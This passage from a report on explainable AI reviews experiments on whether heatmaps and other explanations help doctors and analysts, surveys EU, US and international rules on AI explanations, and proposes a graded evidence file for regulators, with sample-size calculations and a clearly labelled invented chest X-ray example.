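Ordinary heatmaps have done less well. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not significant. The six neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study had rated SmoothGrad the most plausible method.

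Specific explanations may be easier to check, but they don't necessarily reveal every kind of error. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* interviewed participants about several types of explanation for cancer staging. One type let them verify individual lesions and notice local errors, but it did not help them evaluate the logic leading from the lesions to the cancer's stage.

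In all the experiments with positive results, the advice was right at least three quarters of the time, so doctors would have become more accurate just by following it more often. None of these experiments showed that explanations helped doctors reject wrong advice. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose slightly in the first melanoma study, hardly differed with GPT-4's reasoning, and may have fallen slightly with heatmaps of biased models. All three results are compatible with no effect.

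Whether an explanation helps doctors find errors matters most when the model is worse than they expect. An explanation that encourages doctors to follow a good model can be useful even if it does not help them find errors. The same explanation would do harm if the model became wrong more often than right.

### What vignettes cannot show about practice

Vignettes let researchers show many doctors the same patient and give them wrong advice without hurting anyone. They also change the task in ways that could make explanations look better or worse than they would be in a clinic.

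About half of the lesions in the melanoma studies were melanomas, whereas most lesions that dermatologists see in practice are clearly benign. With so many benign lesions, even a small increase in the false alarm rate could lead to many unnecessary operations. The 2025 study included only lesions that had been suspicious enough for a biopsy, and it gave the dermatologists no information about the patient.

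Errors in an experiment may also be unusually easy or hard to notice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used deliberately extreme examples of unsafe advice. Doctors would probably accept more of the borderline errors that an AI makes in practice. The study also paired the same explanation with both safe and unsafe advice for each patient, so the explanation could not help the doctors tell the two apart.

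Most of these experiments included only a few cases per doctor, so, like the fraud studies, they cannot show how doctors would use explanations after months of experience with them. Vignettes also leave out the colleagues doctors can consult in a clinic, the further tests they can order and the other patients waiting, and participants do not have to tell a patient about a mistake.

Higher accuracy on a vignette also may not improve a patient's health, because a correct diagnosis may come too late or lead to the same treatment as a wrong one. The 2026 review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. The 51 studies ranged from surveys to prospective deployments, in which researchers follow the use of a system as it happens. A deployment can show how clinicians use a system with real patients, but it cannot isolate the effect of the explanations unless some clinicians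 receive the same predictions without them.

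## What laws and regulators require of explanations

Some laws require a hospital, lender or carmaker to explain what its AI does. Depending on the law, the explanation goes to the person affected by a decision, the professional using the system or a government inspector. A few laws also require the explanation to accurately reflect how the decision was made. None of the binding rules covered here specifies how to test this accuracy, and none requires evidence that an explanation improves decisions.

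### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are AI components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, include those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Three articles bear on explanations:

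- Article 13 requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to make it transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable".
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available, and must stay aware of automation bias.
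- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Under Article 13, the instructions must also state how accurate the system is. The Act does not require an accuracy figure for the explanation. A provider could therefore supply a SHAP chart with a credit score and report only the accuracy of the score.

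Article 14 comes closer to requiring that explanations be useful, because an interpretation tool that misleads the overseer defeats its purpose. Experiments like Jabbour and colleagues' study of biased models and heatmaps would provide relevant evidence, but the article does not require them.

Article 86 may not require an explanation of the model. A bank might comply by telling an applicant that a loan officer rejected her because of her debts and a low automated score, without explaining what lowered the score.

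The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act, is less clear.

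The delay was partly because the harmonized standards were not ready. These technical documents tell providers how to comply, and a provider that follows them is presumed to have met the corresponding duties. They were still to come in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report. One of the planned standards covers transparency and human oversight, so it could specify how to test an explanation. The European Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

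### A credit check for a €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the dispute over what it had to disclose continued.

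An expert appointed by another Austrian court wanted the agency to provide:

1. the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
2. the mathematical formula;
3. the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
4. the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let her check the answers, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

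The CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But a company cannot use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation.

The words "actually applied" in effect mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, it had to explain how it reached the real one.

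The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which an expert with access to the system can check. Suppose the agency told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. The expert could change that one entry and rerun the assessment.

A true counterfactual can still leave out something important. If changing CK's recorded sex would also have changed the result, the statement about her address would be correct but would hide possible discrimination. The judgment does not say how a company should choose among several true counterfactuals.

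Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU held that they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. That authority or court therefore has a chance to check the explanation against the system, though the CJEU did not specify what checks it should run. The CJEU also held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

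The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A diagnosis by a radiologist who weighs an AI's advice would normally not be covered.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the software be intended to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets this condition.

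The guidance recommends that developers give the professional:

- the intended use and the patients it covers;
- the input data the software needs;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data.

The FDA also says it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's records to the criteria in a treatment guideline. It does not ask developers to test whether that explanation is faithful. It says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but does not specify which cases or what result would be good enough. The guidance is not binding, so developers may meet the legal condition in another way.

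This condition differs from the European rules because a reviewable explanation can help software avoid regulation as a device. Developers therefore have an incentive to provide one, but the exemption also removes the FDA review that might have tested the explanation. The 2022 chest X-ray experiment also showed that doctors do not always reject wrong advice, even when they have a chance to review it.

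The exemption has two limits. First, software that analyzes medical images remains a device however well it explains its output, so the exemption does not cover the X-ray, MRI and skin-image systems described earlier. Second, the FDA does not accept that professionals can independently review advice on urgent decisions, because they lack the time and are more prone to automation bias. For example, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems may be exempt, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined exactly when a decision becomes time-critical.

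### The FDA's draft on testing explanations

For software that does count as a device, the FDA comes closest to asking for evidence about the explanation itself in a draft guidance from January 2025. It warns in an appendix that explanation tools and visualizations "could also significantly mislead users" if developers do not design and validate them well for the people who will use them, so it recommends validating them "through appropriate testing".

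The draft does not define appropriate testing, but other passages indicate what the agency might look for. The draft recommends that developers show that users correctly understand, interpret and apply the information the device gives them. If users can turn heatmaps on or off, the developer should also describe how this might affect their decisions. For clinical validation, the FDA suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A developer could meet all these recommendations without comparing doctors who see only the prediction with doctors who also see the explanation.

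The draft recommends that public summaries describe the type of model, its training and validation data, and the statistical confidence of its predictions. The list does not mention tests of explanations, so the public would not necessarily learn the results of any such tests.

The FDA put the final guidance on the second of two priority lists for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* said it might not appear until late in the year. Even the final guidance would contain only nonbinding recommendations.

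The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts had also agreed on transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Guidance* dates the principles to 13 June 2024 and lists labeling, the user interface and public disclosure among their subjects. They encourage manufacturers to communicate a device's logic where possible, but they are voluntary and do not include a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

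### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the specific reasons, or that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules, the lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the regulation's official interpretations, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This is another legal requirement of faithfulness, and it applies whatever method the lender uses to assess applications.

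The interpretations describe two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a points-based score. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The two methods can give different answers, as this invented example shows:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
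|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Payment history | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 30 | 30 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in payment history (20 points) when compared with applicants who barely passed, but in income (25 points) when compared with all applicants. Both answers are faithful to the score, but they would lead the applicant to different conclusions about what to improve. Shapley values have the same problem because they depend on what replaces a missing feature.

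The lender also does not have to say how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. An American applicant may therefore learn less than CK would if she were told how different data would have changed her result.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to give more detailed guidance on applying these rules to AI. In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation's accuracy. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if that was not the real reason.

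The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents (CFPB, 2025). CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. The Act and Regulation B still apply, so lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have a federal statement that this means validating the output of a method such as SHAP.

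### Risk scores in American courts

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores at sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It also required a written warning to judges about the scores' limitations, including the secrecy of the method. The warning does not explain why a particular defendant received a high score.

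### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors want banks to understand their own models, whether or not a customer asks about them. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' own views, reviewed six guidance documents from five countries. Most did not mention explainability but implied it by requiring that managers understand a model well enough to challenge it, that documentation set out the model's logic, and that independent staff check whether the model is sound.

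Under these requirements, supervisors expect closer checks of riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to count as riskier. The demand for explanations is therefore strongest for the models that are hardest to explain. Explaining a model is even harder when it comes from an outside supplier. In a British survey that the paper cites, about half of the financial firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used because it came from third parties. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must not treat an outside model as fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model.

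A 2025 paper by international insurance supervisors suggests that insurers could be allowed to use complex AI if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognizing the tools' limitations. In one of the paper's examples, a customer is told that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium. The customer cannot work out from this seemingly exact figure how much a cleaner record would save.

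Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that the explanations these tools produce can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They suggest that supervisors could sometimes accept a model that falls short of their explainability standards if it clearly performs better than simpler ones. The bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to stop the model quickly. This trade-off is sensible because tests of a model's outputs may reveal more than an unvalidated explanation. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would limit it to models with a small "explainability gap", and without an accepted measure, supervisors would struggle to judge the size of that gap.

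The US rules have since become looser. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC, which supervises national banks, also rescinded a 2021 handbook that had told examiners to consider whether a model's explainability suited its use (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). Both US documents covered in Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' review are therefore no longer in force.

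The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It would cover a credit model based on decision trees, for example, but not a chatbot that advises borrowers. Supervisors also cannot enforce it as a standard. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

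### Self-driving cars

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant driver supervision. To get a vehicle type approved in a country that applies the regulation, the manufacturer must explain to the approval authority how the system works and show that it does not pose an unreasonable risk. The authority then checks this evidence and tests the car.

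The regulation requires the car to make clear when the driver has to take over and to record events such as emergency maneuvers, but not to explain its individual decisions to passengers. When the system asks the driver to take over, the record includes a broad reason, such as a system failure or an unplanned event. An investigator could learn from this why the system handed back control, but not why it failed to recognize a pedestrian.

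The UN has also been developing a broader regulation for automated driving, centered on a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A manufacturer could include the car's stated reasons as evidence, but would then have to defend them like the rest of the argument. It could also rely on crash rates, simulations and track tests alone. The EU's AI Act adds little for now, because most of its high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars.

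### Voluntary technical standards

The clearest official statement that explanations should be faithful comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which cannot enforce it. NIST published four principles for explainable AI in 2021:

1. Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. Meaningful: the intended users can understand the explanation.
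3. Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST distinguishes explanation accuracy, which corresponds roughly to faithfulness, from decision accuracy. None of its four principles requires an explanation to improve a user's decisions, and NIST set no pass mark for any of them.

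ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification published in 2025, describes what different groups may want from explanations and which methods could provide it. It can help a developer choose a method, but following it does not prove that the resulting explanations are faithful.

### The rules compared

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who receives the explanation | Evidence required about the explanation itself |
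|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (apply from December 2027 or August 2028) | Organizations that use the system and the people who oversee it | No test specified, though overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 (start date unclear) | People affected by certain decisions | No test specified; the explanation must be clear and meaningful |
| GDPR, as interpreted by the CJEU (in force) | People subject to fully automated decisions | Must describe the procedure actually applied; no test specified |
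| FDA guidance on exempt software (current, not binding) | Health professionals | Usability testing in some cases |
| FDA guidance on AI devices (2025 draft, not binding) | Users of the device | Validation through "appropriate testing" |
| US, Canadian and British transparency principles (voluntary) | Health professionals, patients and others | None |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (in force) | People refused credit | Reasons must accurately describe the factors used; no test specified |
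| US bank guidance on model risk (current, not enforceable) | Bank staff and supervisors | No enforceable requirement |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (in force) | Approval authorities, about the system as a whole | None for individual decisions; the evidence concerns safety |
| NIST's four principles (voluntary) | The system's intended users | Explanations should be accurate; no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (voluntary) | Depends on the purpose | None |

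## What evidence a regulator could ask for

The binding rules do not specify how to test an explanation. Researchers have already proposed most of what a regulator would need to specify this, although they were writing mostly for other researchers.

### Published requirements

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the second fraud study, argue that a test of an explanation's practical value needs four things:

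1. A real task, scored by a measure that reflects what the organization is trying to achieve.
2. Real data from the setting where people will use the system.
3. Real users who do the task as part of their job.
4. Sound inference, which means comparison groups that isolate the explanation's effect, enough decisions to detect it, and an analysis that allows for uncertainty.

The 2018 anesthesia study met the first three requirements but not the fourth, because no group saw the risk estimates alone.

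A regulator should also ask for the scoring rule to be fixed before the experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues chose the costs of each type of error partly by consulting the analysts after the experiment had ended. That may be acceptable in research, but a company could use the same freedom to pick costs that favor its product.

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist of five questions for papers on explanations:

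1. Does the paper define the explanation's goal precisely, for a particular use and group of users?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal, instead of just showing pictures?
4. Does it describe a concrete application, instead of a vague benefit such as "helps trust"?
5. Does it test the explanation with people in the intended setting or, if that is impossible, with a validated substitute?

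They concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five criteria, though earlier work has met each one separately.

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose a scorecard for medical devices in *Evaluating Explainability*. All four authors work at the FDA, but the paper is research, not agency policy. The scorecard covers consistency (whether nearly identical images get similar explanations), plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness. The team tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms. The explanatory heatmaps changed noticeably with the radiation dose, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. The scorecard sets no pass marks, because the team thinks each application needs its own.

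Under this framework, an explanation method must pass tests of consistency, plausibility and faithfulness, in that order, before doctors test its usefulness. This saves doctors' time, but a developer might discard a faithful heatmap because it shows the model relying on a shortcut. Lago and colleagues give the example of patient information in the background of an image. Low plausibility should lead to an investigation of the model before anyone rejects the explanation method.

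### When a computed score can replace a user study

User studies are slow, so developers would like to use computed scores instead. Moshkovitz and colleagues would allow this only after someone has shown that the score predicts how well people do a particular task. Until then, they treat the usefulness of a property such as stability or brevity as a hypothesis.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard scores with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The scores generally correlated only weakly with the ratings, and combining more scores did not reliably predict the ratings better. The study measured what people thought of the explanations, not how well they made decisions using them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes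 an experiment that did measure usefulness. Faithfulness scores predicted usefulness poorly, and on two image datasets the more faithful methods tended to be less useful.

If a company wanted to use the deletion score instead of repeated studies with radiologists, it would first have to measure radiologists' accuracy with many explanations whose scores varied widely. It would then have to show that the score also predicted accuracy for explanations it had not used to find the relationship. With the 25 to 30 explanations per dataset in Liedeker and colleagues' study, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. They would need about 85 explanations to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

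A regulator should approve a score only for the task, users and type of explanation in the study that tested it. The approval should also expire, because developers who optimize for a score may find ways to raise it without helping anyone.

### A graded file

A regulator could combine these proposals into a five-part file and require more of the parts as the risk increases. No regulator asks for such a file, and how much to require at each level of risk is a matter of judgment.

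A regulator could ask the company to state who will use the explanation and for which decision, and what it should improve and by how much. It could also ask for a list of the conditions in which the explanation is known to fail. Showing an explanation to a user should count as a claim that it helps. Otherwise, companies could avoid testing by making no claims.

**Faithfulness.** The company should test the exact version of the model it will sell, on data from the places where people will use it. It should choose several different tests before seeing any results, because otherwise it could probably find one that its method passed. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of explanations for models that read documents, found that five faithfulness scores largely agreed with one another, while two others had no correlation with the rest.

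A regulator could ask the company to test its explanation method with **planted faults**. The company trains some copies of the model with a known shortcut and some without, then gives them to investigators who don't know which is which. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that ordinary accuracy tests often miss shortcuts because the test data contain them too. The company should use images with and without the planted signal and measure false alarms on the copies trained without the shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

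The company should use several investigators. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) warns that looking for patterns in a model's outputs is subjective and depends heavily on who does it. Investigators should also be able to edit images and rerun the model. *RoentMod* (2025) describes tools that can add or remove features on a chest X-ray. Finding shortcuts with heatmaps, by contrast, requires experts to review large sets of them.

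A regulator could ask the company to run a randomized experiment with the product's intended users, using the three arms described for clinicians. The explanations would have to come from the product itself, and the company would report results separately for right and wrong predictions.

A regulator could ask the company to track errors after release, and how often users accept wrong predictions, at each site and for each affected group. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, cite a widely used sepsis model that missed 67% of cases in practice despite good results in internal tests. They also recommend checking how people perform without the AI after they have used it for a while, because their skills may decline.

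The most important part depends on what the explanation is for:

| Part of the file | Audit by engineers or inspectors | Support for a professional's decision | Notice to an affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which faults the explanation should reveal | Which decision should improve, and by how much | What the person should be able to check or change |
| Faithfulness | Essential | Needed for any claim about why the model gave its output | Essential; the company changes the stated factor and reruns the model |
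| Planted faults | The main test | Needed if users are expected to notice a faulty model | Checks whether the notice reveals a planted use of sex or race |
| User study | Inspectors look for the planted faults | The main test | People try to spot errors in their data and say what would change the result |
| Monitoring | Repeat the tests after updates | Track the acceptance of wrong predictions | Compare a sample of notices with the model |

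Faithfulness matters less for some kinds of decision support. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that it may be unnecessary if a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output. A display of similar past cases could help the user decide without describing the model's computation.

The amount of evidence should depend on how much harm a misleading explanation could do and how easily that harm could be undone. For a tool that suggests which invoices a clerk should check first, a clear claim, basic faithfulness tests and a log of complaints would be enough. A lender's refusal notices need thorough faithfulness tests and a small study of whether applicants understand them. A system that supports diagnoses or bail decisions should need all five parts. For systems between these extremes, a validated score could replace the user study.

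### How many decisions a user study needs

Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time with a prediction alone, and a company claims that its explanation raises this to 85%. If every decision is independent, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 · (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 900.

Here p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.85. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting a true rise of this size. On the same assumptions, a study with 500 decisions per group, as in the second fraud study, could reliably detect a rise from 80% only if it reached about 87% or more.

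Decisions by the same doctor are not independent, because some doctors are better than others. If each doctor reads m cases and any two of a doctor's results have a correlation of ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions as it would if they were independent. With 50 cases per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many, or about 3,100 decisions from 63 doctors in each group.

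Giving each doctor more cases soon stops helping:

| Cases per doctor | Decisions per group | Doctors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,300 | 131 |
| 50 | about 3,100 | 63 |
| 100 | about 5,400 | 54 |
| 200 | about 9,900 | 50 |

Detecting smaller gains requires a much larger study. To detect a rise from 80% to 82.5%, a study would need about 3,800 independent decisions per group, or 264 doctors reading 50 cases each. The explanations in the two melanoma studies added 0.9 and 2.8 points, so a study designed to detect a 5-point gain could easily miss gains that small.

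A more efficient design has every doctor read some cases with the explanation and different ones without it, in random order, so that differences in skill largely cancel out. If the explanation helped all doctors about equally, 35 doctors reading 50 cases each could replace the 126 in the two groups. However, doctors may carry habits over from one condition to the other. In either design, the cases should come from a large pool, because if every doctor reads the same 50, the result may depend on those particular images.

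### An invented chest X-ray product

Suppose a company applies to sell software that detects pneumonia on the X-rays of adults in emergency departments. The software displays a yes-or-no prediction and a heatmap. The company claims that the heatmap makes emergency doctors 5 percentage points more accurate than they are with the prediction alone, without leading them to accept more wrong predictions. All the results here are invented.

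The heatmaps pass the faithfulness tests on 1,000 X-rays from three hospitals. Hiding the highlighted region lowers the model's probability of pneumonia by an average of 0.30, compared with 0.08 for a region of the same size elsewhere in the lungs. The heatmaps also change completely when the company randomizes the model's weights.

For the planted-fault test, the company trains 80 copies of the model, 40 to rely on a hospital's mark and 40 without that fault. Investigators using the heatmaps flag 34 of the faulty copies but also 12 of the sound ones. If one real model in 20 had such a fault, then among 1,000 models they would flag about 43 of the 50 faulty ones and 285 of the 950 sound ones. Only 13% of the flagged models would be faulty. A suspicious heatmap would therefore be a reason to edit the mark and rerun the model, but not enough to conclude that the model is faulty.

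The user study has 189 doctors in three equal groups. Each reads 50 X-rays, and the model is wrong on ten of them.

| | Doctors alone | With the prediction | With the prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 76.0% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| Correct predictions accepted | – | 89% | 92% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | – | 46% | 55% |

The prediction raises doctors' accuracy by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10). The heatmap adds 0.6 points (−2.9 to 4.1), and this interval excludes the 5-point gain the company claimed. The heatmap also increases the share of wrong predictions that doctors accept by 9 points (2 to 16).

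The regulator should approve the model if it also passes the usual tests of accuracy and safety, but reject the claim about the heatmap. It should also have the company remove the heatmap from the doctors' screen. The heatmap is faithful and did not lower overall accuracy, but it made doctors more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong. With these figures, the gain on correct predictions and the loss on wrong ones cancel out when the model is right 75% of the time. At a hospital where the model was right only 70% of the time, the heatmap would make doctors less accurate.

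The company does not need another study before selling the version without heatmaps, because one group of doctors has already tested it. Its engineers could keep the heatmaps for audits, as long as they confirmed any suspicion by editing images. After release, each hospital could compare a random sample of 200 predictions with confirmed diagnoses every few months. That would measure accuracy to within about 5 or 6 percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious decline.

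### Cost, delay and scarce experts

Companies would object that such studies cost too much and delay useful products. In the invented study, the doctors' time would cost $63,000, assuming 9,450 readings at two minutes each and $200 an hour. Recruiting the doctors and establishing the correct diagnoses could easily cost more than that, but the total would be modest for a product sold to many hospitals. A small company or a hospital that builds its own tool might not be able to afford it, which is one reason to match the requirements to the risk.

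The file also need not delay the model, because a company could sell the predictions first and add the explanations once it had the evidence. Some companies would probably remove explanations instead of testing them. In decision support, patients would lose little from this if nobody had shown that the explanations helped. Lenders that have to give reasons for a refusal could not remove them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the argument that quick, less rigorous methods can give practitioners useful insights sooner. A regulator can accept this argument for engineers debugging their own models, but not for explanations shown to a doctor who has no time to check them.

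The shortage of experts is harder to solve. The three analysts in the fraud studies were the only ones the retailer had for this work. Companies could recruit from several organizations or have each expert work under both conditions. For a rare specialty, a regulator could approve the prediction and, if an ethics committee agreed, let the software show the explanation in a random half of cases. Evidence would then build up during normal use. If only three experts are available, the company should limit its claims to those three.

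### Models that change faster than trials

A company may update its model several times while a user study is under way. The FDA already handles planned updates to medical devices through predetermined change control plans, in which the company describes in advance what it may change and how it will test the result. The company can then make those changes without a new application. The agency finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to Enzai's *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

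Such a plan could also cover the explanation. The company would repeat the faithfulness and planted-fault tests after every update, since these are mostly automatic. It would repeat the user study only if the company changed how the explanation looks, the model began making different kinds of errors, or a validated score fell outside an agreed range.

The verdict on an explanation can also change if the model becomes more accurate. If the invented model were right 90% of the time and doctors responded to the heatmap as before, the heatmap would add 1.8 points instead of 0.6. The company could then apply again, but it would need new data, because doctors might respond differently to a better model.

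### Requiring readable models instead

Regulators should require readable models where they perform as well as black boxes, because this avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations. A lender with a short points-based formula would have little to prove about faithfulness, because the formula is both the model and the explanation. The regulator could ask any company that uses a black box on tabular data to report how a readable model performs on the same data, and to justify using the black box if the difference is small.

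A general requirement to use readable models would go too far, because it would rule out large language models, which have no known readable equivalent, and could keep a more accurate image model out of hospitals. Readable models also need user studies if their makers claim that readability improves decisions, because doctors can be too quick to follow a clear rule that is wrong.

### Testing outcomes and dropping explanations

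The most serious objection is that regulators should test whether a system produces good results and stop asking for explanations. An explanation may add nothing if a model is accurate in every hospital and patient group where doctors use it, and doctors make good decisions with its predictions. This objection is largely right for decision support. A regulator should test outcomes first, and ask for evidence about an explanation only if the company wants to show one.

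However, outcome tests can replace an explanation only if they are good enough. The sepsis model had passed its internal tests. A model that relies on a hospital's mark can also keep passing until the hospital changes the mark, so explanations that help inspectors find such faults are still useful.

Outcome tests also cannot replace a notice to an affected person. Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that where the law requires transparency and the ability to contest a decision, tests of a system's outputs cannot confirm that it complies. Even if a lender's model is right 99% of the time, an applicant it wrongly rejects still needs to know which entry in her file to correct, and a faithful reason for the rejection might tell her.
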